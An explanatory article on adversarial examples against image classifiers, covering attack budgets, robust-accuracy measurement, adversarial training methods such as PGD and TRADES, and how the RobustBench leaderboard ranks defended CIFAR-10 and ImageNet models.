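# Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers and the RobustBench test

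## Adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "airplane". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) are learned from labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make them give the wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated this on deep networks in 2013 and called the altered picture an "adversarial example", a term they coined, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year, and other researchers had fooled simple spam filters in 2004.

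Researchers have since proposed many defences and broken most of them. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made against it, is one that has held up. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by how many test pictures they still label correctly after AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

### What the attacker may change

A picture x reaches the classifier f as a list of numbers, and f returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the answer. If y is the correct class, then Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a change δ that satisfies

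argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with δ ∈ Δ.

In words, the top class of the altered picture is no longer y, and the change δ belongs to Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also requires x + δ to be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. Any wrong class counts here, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

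Most research defines Δ with a norm, a single number for the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one colour value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that δ may have. RobustBench sets an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an L2 budget of 0.5.

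The fractions come from the way computers store colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, normally a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software divides by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps in either direction. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 4, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 12, because no colour value can fall below 0. Under 4/255 the ranges shrink to 196–204, 116–124 and 0–8. The attacker may change every pixel at once, and change each one differently.

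Unlike an L∞ budget, an L2 budget limits the combined change to all the values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can move one value by about 127 steps, or all of them by a little over two steps each. Moving every value by eight steps, as the L∞ budget allows, gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Results under the two norms are therefore not comparable, even on the same pictures.

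Both budgets rest on the assumption that a change this small never alters what a person sees in the picture. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. They also call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, and real attackers seem to work differently. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A crop can change a pixel by far more than eight steps, so the RobustBench budgets exclude it.

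### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change in Δ, which is hard to measure because there are too many changes to test one by one. For a 32-by-32 colour image and a budget of 8/255, an attacker who uses only whole colour steps has up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3780 candidate images.

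Nobody can try every possible perturbation, so an exact check must use the network's structure. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once a checker has fixed which units are on and which are off, it has only a set of linear equations and inequalities left, which a computer can solve easily. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n units allow up to 2^n on-off patterns. The paper describes Reluplex, a program that first tries to solve the linear part without the on-off conditions. Researchers used it to verify properties of 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units and therefore up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

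Cleverer search helps with particular networks, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case as networks grow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an estimate of the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. That proof covers the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), not the two norms that RobustBench uses. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification with a fixed numerical tolerance is NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four units wide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), their report on this year's contest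 between verification programs.

Refuting robustness is much easier than proving it. When two programs in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the altered input, and the organisers run the network on it. A successful attack on a classifier produces the same kind of evidence, an adversarial example showing that the classifier is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, since the images still classified correctly include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others. A badly chosen step size, or too few steps, leaves the bound too high and makes the model look more robust than it is.

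Certification approaches from the other side. One simple method, interval bound propagation, replaces each colour value with the whole range the attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The output is a box that contains every score the attacker could bring about, along with many combinations that no real picture produces. If the correct class wins even at the worst point of the box, the image is certainly robust. If it loses there, the method has proved nothing, because the worst point may correspond to no picture at all. Hence certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof, is a lower bound:

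certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The last step holds because the attacker is free to change nothing.

How useful the lower bound is depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 models of the same design at 8/255. One was trained so that proofs would be easy to find. It had a clean accuracy of 53.69% and a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures. The other had ordinary adversarial training and a clean accuracy of 73.55%. Within a limit of 1,000 seconds, a verifier from the team that won the 2026 competition proved none of the first ten images robust for this second model, and the paper put the model's certified accuracy at about zero. For adversarially trained models, then, nearly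 all the information about robust accuracy comes from attacks rather than certificates. RobustBench reports only upper bounds for much the same reason.

### Attack success rate

Papers that present a new attack usually report its success rate instead, but they differ in which images they count as successes and what total they divide by. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. An attack then makes it mislabel 32 of those 80 and moves 6 of the other 20 from one wrong label to another. Robust accuracy under this attack is 48%, since 48 images are still labeled correctly, but the success rate could be any of four numbers.

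| What counts as a success | Counted over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct label becomes wrong | the 80 initially correct images | 40% |
| A correct label becomes wrong | all 100 images | 32% |
| The label changes at all | all 100 images | 38% |
| The label is wrong after the attack | all 100 images | 52% |

All four conventions are defensible, and papers differ in which they use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of initially correct images, as in the first row. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every change of label over all images, as in the third. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully perturbed images by the number of all images and states that the result gives the same information as robust accuracy. This description best fits the fourth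 row, although the formula alone could also match the second.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions, which require the classifier to give the altered image a label that (1) differs from its label for the original, (2) is wrong for the altered image, or (3) is wrong for the original. The three are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. They differ on images that the classifier mislabels even before they are altered, which tend to be common with strongly defended models. If the classifier labels every clean image correctly, the four rows of the table give the same number, and the success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy.

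Djilani and colleagues prefer the success rate because robust accuracy combines how accurate the classifier was before the attack with how well it resists. This is a fair point, but the success rate alone doesn't show how many images the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a second classifier labels only 60 of the 100 images correctly and loses 12 of them to the attack. The attack's success rate over initially correct images is then 20%, half its rate against the first classifier, yet both classifiers still get 48 images right. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate on initially correct images (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 for the first classifier), so converting between the two measures requires the clean accuracy.

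A single table can also mix denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies network traffic rather than images, reports robustness under attack as a share of initially correct samples, beside certified accuracy as a share of all samples. The paper points out this mismatch, which makes the gap between the two figures look wider than it is.

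### What the attacker has to work with

A threat model defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. True robust accuracy depends only on the first two, because an adversarial example counts against it whether or not anyone could find it. The attacker's knowledge affects the search for these examples, and therefore how close the measured upper bound is to the true value.

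A white-box attacker has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads a model from RobustBench's public collection. The attacker can use them to compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network. The gradient shows, for every colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. NIST also requires a white-box attacker to know the training data and training settings, and classes cases of partial knowledge as "gray-box". Here, any attacker without the weights is called a black-box attacker.

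In a score-based attack, a black-box attacker sends pictures to the model and reads its score for each class. Scores change before the label does, so if a small change to a picture lowers the score of the correct class, the attacker keeps it. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, offered nearly this much access when *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) described it, but it returned scores for only some of the top classes.

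Other services return no scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which labeled a user's pictures without any measure of confidence. A hard-label attack, which many papers call "decision-based", uses only the label. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so the attacker learns very little from most replies.

The attacker can also make adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which is a model the attacker owns, often trained for a similar task. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses full white-box access to the surrogate to make the examples, then tries them on the real target. NIST reports a case outside image recognition in which researchers trained their own copy of the security company Proofpoint's email protection system, studied the copy, and then evaded the real system. Some attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the target.

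Queries take time and often cost money, so papers set a query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may send. In 2018 the company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, after the first 2,500, for a service that detects indecent pictures. A million-query attack would have cost about $2,400. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries per image as the standard budget, which comes to about $24 at the same rate. That budget covers at most three steps on a 32-by-32 picture if the attacker estimates the gradient by changing one colour value at a time, because each step takes more than 3,000 queries.

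Average query counts can also be misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute theirs only from successful attacks on images the classifier initially labeled correctly, so an attack that fails on every hard image can look very efficient. For part of their comparison, they recalculated the averages using only the images on which all the competing attacks succeeded.

### The two image collections

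Nearly all published tests of defended classifiers use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). RobustBench attacks all 10,000 test pictures.

The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, and its photographs vary in size. Classifiers commonly shrink and crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture. The validation set, which researchers generally use for testing, has 50,000 images. Croce and colleagues found it infeasible to run attacks that need heavy computation on so many, so they drew 5,000 at random and used the same ones for every model. They also let each model use its own resolution and cropping, and apply the budget of 4/255 after that step, whatever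 the size of the picture. Attackers may therefore have more pixels to change for one ImageNet model on the leaderboard than for another.

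## Adversarial training, from the 2018 Madry model to the leading models

The lowest-ranked model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly but none under AutoAttack. The top model labels 73.71% correctly under the same attack. Most of the models in between get their robustness from adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, gave the method its standard form. Later researchers have largely kept the method but changed the images and networks they use with it.

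### The min-max objective

Ordinary training chooses weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on picture x when the correct class is y. The network turns its scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

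Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this average:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S is the set of allowed changes (Δ in the previous section), here with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for a given picture and set of weights. E averages that worst-case loss over pictures and labels from the distribution D, which the training set approximates. The minimum is taken over the weights, so training looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Because the attacker chooses δ after the weights are fixed, the loss has to be low for every allowed change, not just the ones a particular attack would find.

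A low enough inner maximum would guarantee robustness on the training images, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. In practice, adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the maximum, which doesn't provide this guarantee.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good the approximation is by attacking individual test pictures, each from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network. Their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, and AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the version on RobustBench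 to 44.04%.

The weight update involves an approximation too. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, implies that for a smooth function, the gradient at the worst-case picture gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Training can therefore use the adversarial example like any other training picture. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU units aren't smooth and the attack doesn't find the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the loss fell steadily.

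### One training step

Training goes through the pictures in batches, often of 128. For each picture, the program picks a random starting point inside the allowed box and then runs projected gradient descent (PGD):

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and let each value change by at most 8/255.

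The pixel from the previous section has red 200, green 120 and blue 4. In this example, its random start is 203, 115 and 7, and the gradient points towards more red and less blue at every step. For green, it points towards lower values for the first four steps, then towards higher ones because changes elsewhere in the picture have altered this pixel's effect.

| | Red (192–208) | Green (112–128) | Blue (0–12) |
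|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 203 | 115 | 7 |
| Step 1 | 205 | 113 | 5 |
| Step 2 | 207 | 112, clipped from 111 | 3 |
| Step 3 | 208, clipped from 209 | 112, clipped from 110 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 208, clipped from 210 | 112, clipped from 110 | 0, clipped from −1 |
| Step 5 | 208, clipped from 210 | 114 | 0, clipped from −2 |
| Step 6 | 208, clipped from 210 | 116 | 0, clipped from −2 |
| Step 7 | 208, clipped from 210 | 118 | 0, clipped from −2 |

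Red ends at the edge of the budget. Blue stops at 0, four levels below its original value. Green ends inside its range. Real starting points are rarely whole numbers, and PGD doesn't round them. The program runs the attack on all 3,072 colour values at once, computes the loss on the final picture with the original label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It then discards the altered picture. When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and uses the updated weights.

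Training with a single-step attack would take much less computation. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, changes every pixel value by the full budget in one step. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on images made this way at a large budget learned to fit them but had no robustness to PGD. Gowal and colleagues warn that using fewer than seven steps often produces a network whose gradients are a poor guide for the attack, unless the trainers take special care. They found no significant gain from using more than ten.

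Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another of each. With K steps, a batch therefore needs K + 1 passes in each direction, while ordinary training needs one. That is eight times the work for seven steps and eleven times for ten. Gowal and colleagues, in their basic setting, went through the 50,000 training pictures 200 times with ten steps, or about 110 million passes in each direction. This took about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips, for a network with 36 million weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this extra computation as the reason the method is hard to scale up.

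The network also has to be large. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Their main CIFAR-10 model was ten times wider than the standard design they started from.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, that an allowed change can push them across. The two add up to the robust error, and the method built on this split, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

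L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ∈S KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. This term penalises a network whose answer changes under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. β sets the weight of the penalty. PGD finds δ as before, but now increases the divergence. It can't start from the clean picture, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise.

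Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Going from β = 1 to β = 5 lowered clean accuracy by about as many points as it raised robust accuracy.

They also give a toy example in which the conflict can't be avoided. Points lie on a line, and the correct class alternates between one interval of length ε and the next. A classifier that makes no natural errors fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. But here a change within the attack budget can alter the true class, which the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are supposed to rule out. The example shows that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't prove that one is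 unavoidable for photographs.

Zhang and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 84.92% for their larger network with β = 6, and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered this upper bound on robust accuracy only to 56.43%. RobustBench lists 53.08% under AutoAttack, a different set of attacks, which is about three points lower even at a budget very slightly below 8/255.

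TRADES is well known, but how much it contributes is less clear. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same network with both losses, robust accuracy was 50.80% with the original loss and 51.91% with TRADES. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 with the original loss gave 51.81%. Most of the advantage of TRADES on that network might therefore come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. A TRADES entry also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers had less access because the defended models returned only labels.

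### More pictures, real and generated

The second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be used to train on unlabelled pictures. Earlier work had given a theoretical reason to want more pictures, by showing that in a simple model with two overlapping clouds of points, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in this model the additional examples need no labels.

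Carmon and colleagues then tried it on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and they used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable pictures from the rest. They labelled these with an ordinarily trained network, then used TRADES to train a new network on them and the original data. Under the attacks they used, robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model. AutoAttack later lowered the new figure to 59.53%. Ordinary training on the same extra pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the pictures alone don't make a network robust. The predicted labels seem to do little harm, since replacing them with the true labels on a set of house-number photographs added at most one point.

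The choice of pictures matters as well as the number. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with a different classifier and got 57.29% robust accuracy with 200,000 extra pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They took the small drop as a sign that the last pictures added were less relevant. The drop could also be chance, since repeated runs of their baseline with extra data varied by about a quarter of a point.

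Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and found several small gains that add up. One came from keeping a running average of the weights, updated at every training step by θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ just below 1. Using this average as the finished model added 1.41 points without extra data and 0.73 with it. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function added about one point. They combined these changes with TRADES and a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, 16 times the basic width, and 267 million weights. This network reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it.

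That left a gap of almost nine points between training with and without outside data. Part of the cause was robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training pictures late in training but falls on new ones. The usual remedy was to stop training early. Standard tricks for varying the training pictures had not raised the best robust accuracy. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that one of them, CutMix, does so when combined with weight averaging. CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another. By itself it barely changed the best robust accuracy, but it prevented the later decline, so the average drew on many good sets of weights instead of increasingly poor ones. The combination reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside data. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021),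 a later version of the work, again found that CutMix avoids the decline while Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, does not.

Rebuffi and colleagues also generated new training pictures with a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into images. They trained it only on CIFAR-10's training set, so it used no outside photographs. They say the generated pictures help because they are more varied than those made by CutMix and similar methods, which stay close to the originals. With a million generated pictures and CutMix, WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to Gowal and colleagues' result with 500,000 real pictures.

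Later models used far more. RobustBench lists several networks of this same design trained with generated pictures, including these three:

- 1 million pictures (2021): 64.25% robust accuracy
- 100 million pictures (2021): 66.11%
- 50 million pictures (2023): 70.69%

The last comes from Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. It used half as many generated pictures as the second and did 4.6 points better. The newer diffusion models explain the gain, according to the title, but the leaderboard entries can't rule out other differences in training. Peng and colleagues, in *Robust Principles* (2023), changed the network's design and also used 50 million generated pictures. Their score of 71.07% is better than Wang and colleagues' by 38 of the 10,000 test pictures. For comparison, ten training runs of Gowal and colleagues' baseline without extra data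 varied by about 23 pictures either way.

### The leading CIFAR-10 models

The best score is 73.71%, from a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied how robustness grows with scale. The model has 94 layers and was trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 for every real image in the training set.

| Training recipe | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
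| Original adversarial training (2018) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with guessed labels (2019) | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Weight averaging, larger network (2020) | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| The same with outside data (2020) | 500,000 real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| CutMix and generated pictures (2021) | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.25% |
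| Better diffusion models (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Changed network design (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Larger network, more pictures (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy has risen along with robustness. More training images and larger networks have improved both, although TRADES exchanges one for the other when the amount of data and the network size are fixed.

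A network modified with MeanSparse (2024) has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader. MeanSparse changes a network after adversarial training. For each internal feature, it removes small deviations from the feature's average and lets larger ones through. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to ordinary accuracy but carry much of the attacker's change. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, ranks the modified network first by AutoAttack accuracy.

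But where MeanSparse has flattened a feature, small changes to the input have no effect on it, so the gradient through that point is zero and PGD gets no guidance. An attacker can get round this by running the real network forwards and substituting a smooth function when computing the gradient. This technique, called BPDA, brought the score down to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so MeanSparse comes second. The same thing has happened elsewhere, including on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

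| Test | Unmodified network | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, changed network design | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-100 score and both of the lower L∞ scores on CIFAR-10 to BPDA. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't show which network is more robust. Still, the apparent gain disappears in the last column of every row, and there is no good reason left to think that MeanSparse adds robustness.

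No model from 2025 or 2026 appears in the ranking. Bunzel noted in 2026 that RobustBench's newest model dated from 2024.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet the gains have come mostly from the networks. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench used no additional training data. The budget is also half as large, at 4/255, so the scores don't compare directly with those on CIFAR-10. The model list that Croce and colleagues maintain for RobustBench gives these figures:

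| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem (2023) | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem (2023) | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| Swin-L (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

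The two 2020 models come from Salman and colleagues' *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, and both use older convolutional designs, which scan a picture with small filters. Singh, Croce and Hein observe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that adversarial training had at that point been studied mainly on small pictures and on networks of this kind. In that paper they turned to newer designs, including ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and vision transformers, the other main family, which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

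Both families normally begin with a PatchStem, a layer that turns each separate patch into a list of numbers in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a ConvStem, a short series of overlapping filters. They report that this small change made the networks markedly more robust, especially against L1 and L2 attacks, which the training had not included. The smallest ConvNeXt in the table is about the size of a ResNet-50 and scores 14.5 points higher, though its newer design and training scheme also contribute to that difference.

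Liu and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) supplied the plain ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L models. Their ConvNeXt-L does slightly better than the ConvStem version, but at the next size down the ConvStem version leads by 0.32 points. The two groups trained their networks differently, so comparing their leaderboard scores doesn't isolate the effect of the stem.

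The current leader, MIMIR, also uses Swin-L, a transformer, and adds masked image modelling, in which the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. MIMIR leads Liu and colleagues' model by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test photographs.

TRADES may suit ImageNet less well. *THAT* (2021) points out that the divergence term in TRADES sums contributions from every class. With 1,000 classes, the many very unlikely ones can dominate the sum, and training then focuses on differences that barely affect the prediction.

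### What the training changes in a network

Adversarial training makes a network's scores change less when the picture changes slightly. TRADES trains for this directly, and the original objective has a similar effect because it requires the loss to stay low across the whole allowed box. When Mądry and colleagues ran the same attack on standard and adversarially trained networks, it reached far lower losses on the adversarially trained ones. An attacker who can see the scores therefore has smaller differences to work with.

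The loss also discourages confidence. Suppose there are two classes and an attack succeeds on 30% of the training pictures whatever the network does. If the network always gives probability c to the class it chooses, its average loss is −0.7 ln c − 0.3 ln(1 − c). This is smallest at c = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. At c = 0.99 it is about 1.39. Real training is more complicated, but high confidence still raises the loss when many attacks succeed.

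Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks also have little effect on adversarially trained ones. Transfer attacks on these models work much better when the surrogate is adversarially trained too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy lowered it only to 86.0%, while examples made on a separate, adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. The same attack on the model itself lowered it to 50.0%.

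Robustness to small changes doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. But adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur.

The best-documented cost is clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison:

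| Test | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The first column combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy gained from better networks and, in some cases, enormous training sets. The second column is closer to the effect of adversarial training, and two direct comparisons on CIFAR-10 support it. Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 extra pictures for both ordinary training and their own method, and got 96.4% and 89.7%, a loss of 6.7 points.

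The measured gap is much smaller for the leading CIFAR-10 models, but it probably understates how much accuracy adversarial training loses. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, so he used that of a smaller network, 95.34%. Wang and colleagues' model is only about two points below that, but it also trained on 50 million generated images that the ordinary network did not have.

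Some researchers recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 model of this kind, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 69.71%, one point below that of Wang and colleagues' network.

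## How RobustBench admits and ranks models

By 2021 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the defences in them worked. Researchers usually test their own defences, and a badly chosen attack makes a defence look better than it is. Rice and colleagues, for example, reported a robust accuracy of 58% for a CIFAR-10 network in 2020, but AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.42%, and some other defences fell further. Designing an attack for the particular defence (an adaptive attack) helps, but Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose developers had already tried this. Croce and colleagues therefore set up RobustBench to run the same strong attacks on every model, independently of the people who submit it.

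Competitions held before RobustBench, in 2017 and 2018, closed at a deadline, so later defences could not enter. RobustML, a website, relied on outsiders to test the defences it listed, and too few of them did. DEEPSEC, a comparison of many attacks and defences, reported average accuracy over the attacks, which can overstate robustness. If two attacks each make a model misclassify a different 30 of 100 images, the average accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who tries both leaves only 40 images correctly classified. RobustBench counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the sequence.

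### The three admission rules

Many broken defences relied on the same few techniques, which made standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues exclude models that use these techniques.

The first rule is that a model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input image. This excludes defences that rely on coarsely rounding the input. Suppose a defence rounds every input colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker allowed to change the value by up to 8 can still raise 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the harmful changes are still possible. Attacks that work without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA, the workaround that exposed MeanSparse, must be adapted to each defence. Croce and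 colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

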